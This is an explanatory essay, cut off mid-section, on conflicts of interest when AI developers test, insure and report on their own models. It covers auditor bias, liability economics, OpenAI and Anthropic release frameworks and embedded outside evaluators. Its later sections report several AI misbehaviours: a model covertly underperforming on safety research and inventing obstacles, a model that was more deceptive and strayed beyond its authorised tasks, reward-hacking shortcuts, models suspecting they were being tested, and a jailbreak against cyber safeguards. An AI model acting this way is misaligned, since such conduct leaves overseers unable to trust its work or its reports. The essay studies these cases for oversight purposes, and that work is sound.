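# Conflicts of interest when AI developers assess, insure or report on their own systems

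## How knowing a system best can conflict with judging it fairly

Someone has a conflict of interest when they must judge impartially but stand to gain from one particular judgment. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have this conflict whenever they judge their own products. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains a large model, tests it for danger, decides whether to release it, and is often the first to find out when it does harm. The company can sell the model if the tests indicate that it is safe, but if they indicate that it is dangerous, the company faces delay and expense and may lose its lead over a rival.

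The developer with a stake in how its model is judged also knows that model better than anyone else does. An assessor with nothing at stake may know too little to judge it well. Accountants, bankers and aircraft makers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and much of the evidence about it comes from their fields.

### Three roles beyond building

A developer can add three roles to that of building a system: assessing it, insuring it, and reporting what goes wrong with it.

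Take assessing first. Before releasing a chatbot, the developer's staff ask it in many different ways for help with making a nerve agent, and the company decides from the answers whether the model can go out. This is first-party assessment, a safety test or review that a developer carries out on its own system. The results usually appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on how it tested the model and what it found. Officials and customers tend to rely on those published results and seldom run tests of their own, according to Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*

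A third-party assessment is a test or review by a body that neither builds nor buys the system. The body's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who gives it access. In many industries the assessed firm chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement known as "auditee pays".

A maker of driverless taxis might promise to cover any injury they cause, either from its own funds or through an insurance company it owns (a captive insurer). It would then have to estimate how dangerous its own taxis are and, after a crash, decide whether the injured person's claim is valid.

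If an AI coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the developer reads the assistant's logs, works out what happened and writes an incident report, which is an account of a harmful or dangerous event given to a regulator, the victims or the public. When the developer has also tested and insured the assistant, an honest report may show that the developer's own test was wrong and that its own insurance fund has to pay.

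Developers are attractive for all this work because they have an information advantage, which means they can know things about a system that outsiders cannot learn, or can learn only later and at greater cost. A developer can examine a model's internal workings, read its training records, and test versions with the safeguards removed. Most outside assessors have only "black-box" access, which lets them type in questions and see the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that company statements lack credibility even though they are based on inside access, and that outsiders without the conflict of interest often lack the access they would need.

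### Who pays when the judgment is wrong

A developer that expected to pay for every harm its models caused would have a strong incentive to judge those models accurately. Two well-known problems weaken that incentive.

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, so the threat of damages deters it too little. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell explains that an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because that is all it can lose. Write x for the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) for the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L for the loss if the accident happens. Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)L. But a firm with assets y, smaller than L, can lose only y, so if it is indifferent to risk it minimises x + p(x)y instead. Each dollar spent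 on care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little, and if y is low enough it spends nothing. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

Insurance can help, but a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to buy it. If a firm with $30,000 in assets bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would go towards the part of the loss that it could never have paid itself.

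Insurance also brings moral hazard, because people have less reason to take care when someone else will pay for the loss. An insurer can counter this by monitoring its customer and charging more for carelessness. But if it cannot tell how well a utility trains its operators, for example, cover gives the utility less reason to train them. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds the same pattern when the law requires insurance, which tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to reduce care if they cannot. So the information advantage matters here too. A developer that bears its own losses avoids this moral hazard because it has not passed the loss to anyone, but it can still be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes.

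How far this applies to AI developers depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could. Several startups plausibly could not on their 2025 finances, though those figures have dated quickly because the industry is growing so fast. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so also has a stake in the subject, had expected judgment-proofness to be the main distortion but concluded that it was not. Trout doubted that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident, and put more weight on the race for market share.

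### Five ways a stake changes the answer

The plainest case is concealment, where someone knows that the answer is bad and hides it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes the American company Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Regulators found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had conspired to keep the accurate figures from the public. An insider is well placed to conceal bad results because it holds the records. But concealment is deliberate, and the people involved sometimes leave behind a memo or a witness. When they do, the law is fairly good at punishing it.

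Moore and colleagues are mainly concerned with unconscious bias, and think deliberate corruption is the exception. In the process they call "moral seduction", pressures build up slowly on professionals who still believe they are objective. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence that favours it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. They will also approve a slanted proposal that they would hesitate to make themselves, which matters because an auditor mostly approves or rejects accounts that the client has drawn up. Small concessions also lead to larger ones. In one year the auditor lets a borderline practice through. The next year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean questioning last year's decision. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear breach in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth year both are covering up.

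That was theory, though it drew on a good deal of psychology. Three of the four researchers who proposed it then tested part of it in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). They gave 139 auditors from one of America's Big Four accounting firms five accounting cases for which the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, although the auditors' pay didn't depend on their answers and they didn't have to face a client.

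Eight percentage points is a modest gap. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. But these auditors had strong reasons to watch for bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

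A second experiment tested whether people can drop the bias when they are paid to be accurate. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same file. The agents advised their clients and then privately estimated the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to the figure set by a panel of professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million, while the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. Whether an agent earned a flat fee or a share of the result made no significant difference. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the panel's. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts'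 figure, but only 25% of agents were that close.

An AI developer can pay its safety testers fixed salaries and tell them to be objective, but in these experiments neither a flat fee nor instructions to be objective removed the bias. Test results for AI models also leave plenty of room for judgment, such as whether a half-correct answer about a pathogen counts as real help to a terrorist.

The evidence has limits, since the last two experiments used amateurs with small sums at stake. Expertise may also protect against bias. In a laboratory experiment with European auditors, Guiral and Rodgers found that it reduced unconscious bias in judging whether a company would survive. Moore and colleagues had found that years of experience made no difference to their auditors' answers, so the effect may depend on which kind of expertise is measured. On policy, a critic named Nelson argued for trusting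 the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing carried the greater risk.

**The choice of what to test** can bias an assessment even when every individual test is honest, because the tests may leave out the areas where the system does badly. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at AI developers and related organisations in September 2025. One, from a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Interviewees gave a similar reason for the heavy testing for offensive content, which embarrasses a company in public. Trout makes a parallel argument about rare catastrophes. Fixing a chatbot that invents facts wins business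 because customers notice, but work on a disaster that may never happen earns no such reward, so a company in a hurry will tend to neglect it. Some gaps have an innocent explanation, however, because good methods barely exist for measuring privacy or the working conditions of the people who label data.

Developers also choose **what to publish** about their own systems. Reuel and colleagues scored reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of that gap probably arises because the researchers searched for outside papers topic by topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. The scores don't measure whether the tests were sound, and the study did not cover dangers such as biological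 weapons.

Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one in the study. These declines are harder to explain away because the companies had already shown that they could report such things. One interviewee said of bias, "it's something we downplay", and another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

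Finally, **pressure of time and money** affects even people who have no wish to hide anything. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI developers to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off early so that a release can meet its date. An internal watchdog may have little power to resist such pressure. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but Moore and colleagues report that the firm's leaders overruled the group when it objected to the accounts of the energy company Enron. The penalty for giving way is uncertain and years off, while an angry client or a missed launch is an immediate problem.

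### The case for the insider

An outsider would not necessarily judge an AI system better than its developer, because the people with the largest stake in a subject are often those who know most about it. Moore and colleagues take this objection seriously, and in AI it has at least four parts.

The first is access, because some facts exist only inside the company. An outsider can measure whether a chatbot's answers are biased, but cannot find out how much computing power went into training it, or how many people labelled the data and in which countries, unless the developer discloses this. Reuel and colleagues found that only about 8% of developers' own reports mentioned labour, and that outside researchers did little to fill the gap. A developer may also use a dangerous system only internally, which leaves outsiders nothing to test.

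A company's own staff can also test a model sooner, both during training and after each update. An outsider who first needs a contract, a login and a briefing will usually start later. Developers change their models constantly, so an outside review that was accurate when it was written can be misleading within weeks.

Few people know how to test the newest models, and many of them work for the companies that build those models. Brundage and colleagues note that governments struggle to hire and keep such experts. Aviation regulators have faced the same shortage, and it is one argument for delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's employees approve its designs on the regulator's behalf.

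The need for secrecy is a serious argument for having developers assess their own systems, though it is the one that critics of the industry are most inclined to dismiss. A full account of how a model could help with a chemical weapon is dangerous, and details of a safeguard help people break it. A developer also has to protect trade secrets and its customers' private data. Each additional person who sees this material could leak it.

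Defenders of insiders can add that a company has a reputation to protect. Moore and colleagues accept that accounting firms want to avoid scandal and lawsuits, but doubt that these distant threats outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client, especially for an individual whose career depends on that client.

### A release test in numbers

How much independence is worth giving up for better information? An example with invented numbers, for illustration only, shows what the answer depends on.

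Suppose developers finish 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm, and holding back a safe one does 10. The developer's test catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It therefore lets 5 dangerous models through (500 units of harm) and holds back 45 safe ones (450 units), for a total of 950. The outsider's test catches 75% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 15% of the safe ones, so it lets 25 dangerous models through and holds back 135 safe ones, for a total of 3,850.

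| Rule for release | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the developer's test | 5 | 45 | 950 |
| Obey the outsider's test | 25 | 135 | 3,850 |
| Hold back everything | 0 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |

If everyone obeys the results, the developer's test is about four times better than the outsider's. But the developer decides whether to act on its own warnings. Its test flags 140 models, of which 95 are dangerous and 45 are safe. If it overrides a share b of those warnings, either deliberately or by talking itself into a milder reading, it releases 95b more dangerous models, which adds 9,500b to the total, and 45b more safe ones, which subtracts 450b. The total becomes 950 + 9,050b. This stays below the outsider's 3,850 until b reaches about 0.32, so the developer could ignore three in ten warnings and still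 do better than an honest outsider.

This counts in the insider's favour, and the formula probably understates the advantage, because it treats all warnings alike, while a developer would presumably override its weakest ones first. But a developer that obeys every warning can still catch fewer dangerous models if it picks tests that miss inconvenient dangers. If its false alarms stay the same, it loses its lead over the outsider once it catches fewer than 66% of the dangerous models.

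A flagged model is dangerous with probability 95/140, or about 68%, so releasing it causes an expected harm of about 68 units. Suppose the developer loses 10 units from any delay, whether or not the model is dangerous, and expects to bear a share s of the harm. It then expects to lose 68s units by releasing the model and 10 by waiting, so it overrides the warning whenever s is below about 15%. Every warning looks the same in this example, so a developer below that threshold ignores them all. The loss to society then rises to 10,000 units, which is worse than holding back every model.

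Several of the problems above lower s. A judgment-proof firm bears only the part of the harm that its assets can cover. An insured firm passes on most of the rest. A firm that controls the evidence may expect that nobody will trace the harm to it. Trout's race for market share instead makes delay more expensive. If waiting costs the developer 30 instead of 10, it overrides unless it bears at least 44% of the harm. If waiting costs more than about 68, it releases even if it bears all of the harm.

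An outsider needs the power to decide as well as independence. If the outsider can only advise, the developer still makes the decision, and the outsider's warnings are easier to dismiss because they are less accurate. Of the 210 models the outsider flags, 75 (36%) are dangerous. By the same reasoning, the developer ignores the warnings whenever it bears less than 28% of the harm.

If the outsider has the developer's access and skill, and the power to stop a release, the cost is 950. So access and independence can, in principle, go together. The outsider would still need protection from conflicts of interest of its own, such as a fee that depends on pleasing the developer, or so much fear of blame that it blocks every release.

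Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI systems, propose giving independent auditors deep access to confidential material. The auditors would see some of it only on the company's premises and under strict non-disclosure agreements. Companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts, and hired hackers access to their networks, on comparable terms. The hardest part is ruling out deception, because an auditor would have to confirm that the developer had shown it every relevant model and training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the two most demanding levels of audit they describe were not yet feasible.

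## Frontier developers that test their own models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether their own new models are safe enough to release, under rules they wrote themselves. Each company publishes its rules in a safety framework, which describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

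The company decides whether to release a model, though governments can still intervene afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of Anthropic releasing it in June 2026.

### How a test result becomes a release

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. The framework requires safeguards before release for High models and during development for Critical ones. OpenAI chose which dangers to track, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and decided where each level begins.

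OpenAI's staff run the tests, including automated ones that they can repeat as the model changes, and experts add slower, deeper studies. The staff write one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on its safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The leaders can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI remove that power.

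OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives its testers a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 version, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about which tests OpenAI must run, so readers have to look in the system cards. OpenAI had also not worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. This now matters in practice because OpenAI has since rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cyberattacks.

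Anthropic describes its procedure in more detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers systems that could automate research, including AI research.

Anthropic's own experts assess the dangers its models pose and draft a Risk Report, which must also explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power to appoint directors. A Risk Report appears every three to six months,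 so many releases fall between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of it.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its officer, chief executive, board or trust can each decide that the cuts are that serious. The trust can also ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments will normally arrive after the chief executive has decided. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board's own.

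At Anthropic, one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. There are some safeguards. Staff can complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member receives complaints about the officer. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so hiding a bad result from the public would require many people to stay silent, although this does little to counter a bias they share.

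### What happens if a rival releases first

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause was among the parts of the new framework that critics attacked, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

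Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* on the research blog of the policy institute GovAI. The current policy lists the protections that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

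Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model that crosses the research threshold, or will have one imminently, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or else, in the policy's words, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it must contain the risk at least as well as they have.

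Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless rival, when a company has the most to lose by waiting, or when the evidence about rivals is unclear. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information it needs about them. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances but does not promise to do so.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, withholding another prevents less harm. Anthropic also fears that careful developers would fall behind and lose their ability to do safety research, leaving those with the weakest protections to set the pace of development.

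In the invented release example above, releasing a flagged model caused about 68 units of expected harm, and holding it back caused society a loss of about 3, since roughly a third of flagged models were safe. Suppose a rival's model would cause a share f of that harm anyway. Release then adds 68(1 − f) units of harm, which is less than society's loss from waiting once f exceeds about 95%. A developer that loses 10 units from any delay would prefer to release once f exceeds about 85%, even if it had to pay for all the harm it added. This calculation leaves out the long-term effect of falling behind, but it suggests that a rival's model has to be a very close substitute to justify release, and that the developer will accept this justification when the substitute is not close enough.

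The company also estimates f. Anthropic requires explicit approval from the board and the trust when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed. OpenAI relies on its public acknowledgement, which would at least let outsiders dispute the estimate.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, defends the changes. It argues that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not make similar ones, and that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

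The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, was harsher in its July 2026 index. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Anthropic's safety framework got a B-, the highest grade in that category. Reviewers criticized the frameworks for sometimes lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

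These grades are expert opinions, and the institute keeps each reviewer's marks confidential. One of the seven reviewers runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. But the finding about pause pledges doesn't depend on the grades, since anyone can read the change in Anthropic's policy.

### Writing the rules and interpreting them

Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Some changes have made the company more accountable. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

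Others have made the rules easier to meet. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that very few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic changed the standard to correct it or to make the release easier.

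Anthropic's log of the policy's history (2026) lists four occasions, reported in October 2024, when the company had not met the letter of its own rules. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Omitting these can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly.

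Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting a three-day delay that few people would otherwise have known about. But the company that missed the deadline also judged the lapse harmless and moved the deadline.

OpenAI faced a more public dispute over the meaning of its rules in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High for cyberattacks. Under its Preparedness Framework, a High rating for cyberattacks also calls for safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework and possibly a new California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

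OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's system card. It was harder for outsiders to answer OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI knew best what it had meant by its own wording and had itself judged that the model could not work independently for long. Even if OpenAI's reading was sincere, the company resolved an ambiguity in its own favour while a finished model was waiting for release, much as the auditors in Moore and colleagues' account interpret borderline rules in a client's favour.

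### When a developer's tests count against it

A developer's tests of its own model can produce results that are inconvenient for the developer. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

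This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. No regulator forced the decision, and the company gave up a launch while competing with Anthropic and Google. We can't tell from this case how often OpenAI overrides its tests, because warnings that its leaders ignore may never become public. Customers would also have noticed the faults, so safety and commercial interest both favored delay, which would not be true for the rare catastrophes that Trout worries about. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

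More surprisingly, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), also published in November, that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

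The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of those tasks would arguably have been right. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause.

Outsiders could hardly have found all this. The first signs came from employees using the model in their own research, and seeing the gap grow required versions of the model from different stages of training. An outsider with access to GPT-6 Astra could have run the matched tasks, but would have needed a reason to try them.

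The episode reflects better on OpenAI's candour than on its tests, because the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI also had a strong motive to investigate, since the model was spoiling the company's own research. When a model harms outsiders, the developer does not usually bear the damage itself.

Developers increasingly use models to help check models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. If a model can quietly do worse on safety work, a developer may not be able to take that help at face value, however honest its staff are. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

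### Outsiders who need the developer's permission

For several years developers have invited outside organisations to test models, usually a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before release, as happened in OpenAI's intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo adds that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. On procedures, Apollo cites the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, a study of four companies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

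Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to do the deeper work it recommends, but the GPT-6 Astra case supports the argument.

Deeper access has come with conditions. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI also answered questions about the model's training. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and explained in a published note on the terms that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR added that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval.

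METR may have lost nothing of substance by letting a company's communications staff stop its report, but readers could not check this. A reassuring conclusion is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked the report. METR disclosed the terms, which at least let readers decide how much to discount its findings.

OpenAI has also tried to shape how outsiders test models. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, May 2026) asks evaluators to state exactly which claim a test supports and to report the tools, budget and setup they used. It asks anyone measuring what an OpenAI model can do to run at least a baseline through Codex, the company's own coding tool. It also recommends checking for several ways a score can mislead.

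Reward hacking is when a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. METR measures models by the length of task they can complete, counted in the hours a human would need. The initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. It fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes were shortcuts and METR stopped counting them.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, or do well because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but in 52% of those trials its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. None of the comparison trials did. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI had given it the traces.

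OpenAI hopes that its playbook for evaluators will inform national and international standards, and much of the advice in it makes the company's own models look more dangerous. OpenAI asks evaluators to use the strongest realistic setup, and to treat a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with a larger budget. The advice on shortcuts lowers scores, as METR's did, and so does a warning that testers can overstate a risk by giving an attack too large a budget, but both are also sound. Suspicion is natural when an assessed company writes guidance for its assessors, but a self-serving bias would be easier to find in how OpenAI applied the advice than in the text.

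Developers have since begun letting evaluators into their offices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he heads, committed to "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" earlier that autumn. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require METR to black out certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

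OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. This review is especially relevant to conflicts of interest because Transluce's staff will check the developer's own tests as well as the model.

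The terms leave OpenAI with considerable control over the evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the gap limits its conclusions.

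This last right is useful because readers who know that evidence is missing can allow for it. It is also better than needing the company's approval for the whole report.

Others were disappointed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

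The independence of these evaluators is a separate issue from what they can see. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

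Anthropic's rules for the reviewers of its Risk Reports address some of these conflicts. The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Friendship and a shared outlook are harder to exclude in such a small field. The possibility that a company will withdraw access seems the most serious problem, because an evaluator that values its access has a reason to avoid a quarrel even if the company never threatens to end it.

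A developer can also buy the companies that do the testing. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose tools other companies use to test AI applications for security flaws. The purchase brought expertise into OpenAI, but Promptfoo's customers would now be testing OpenAI's models with OpenAI's software. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even without a sale, an assessor may find it harder to criticize a company that could one day buy it for a large sum.

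### When insiders and outsiders measure the same thing

A direct test of self-assessment would compare a developer's score with an outsider's for the same model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, which built the test, scored the released model at about 10% the following April. Epoch said the gap might be due to OpenAI using a better setup or more computing power, or to differences between OpenAI's 180 problems and Epoch's later set of 290. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

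The gap shows how much the result depends on the tester's choices, though it does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated. OpenAI gained from a high score in mathematics, but a developer measuring danger gains from a low one and could get it by making the opposite choices. One such choice is how much text the model can process during a test. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised that limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

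The institute has also supported a developer's alarming conclusion about its own models. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which it considered support for OpenAI's own Critical rating. The models had their safeguards off and faced no defenders, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. The institute's findings on OpenAI's safeguards earlier that year were less reassuring, because its experts found a single method of attack that got GPT-5.5 to answer all the malicious cyber questions OpenAI had supplied for the test.

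Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those from the bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) that it ran between April and September 2026. Its goal was to match or beat all the outside participants combined, and in October it declared the goal met, based on its own assessment. The result would be strong evidence for the insider's advantage if someone independent confirmed it.

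METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closest to the ideal comparison, because METR examined the unredacted report. The issue was whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research enough to cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings two years' progress, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. In the policy's example, a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

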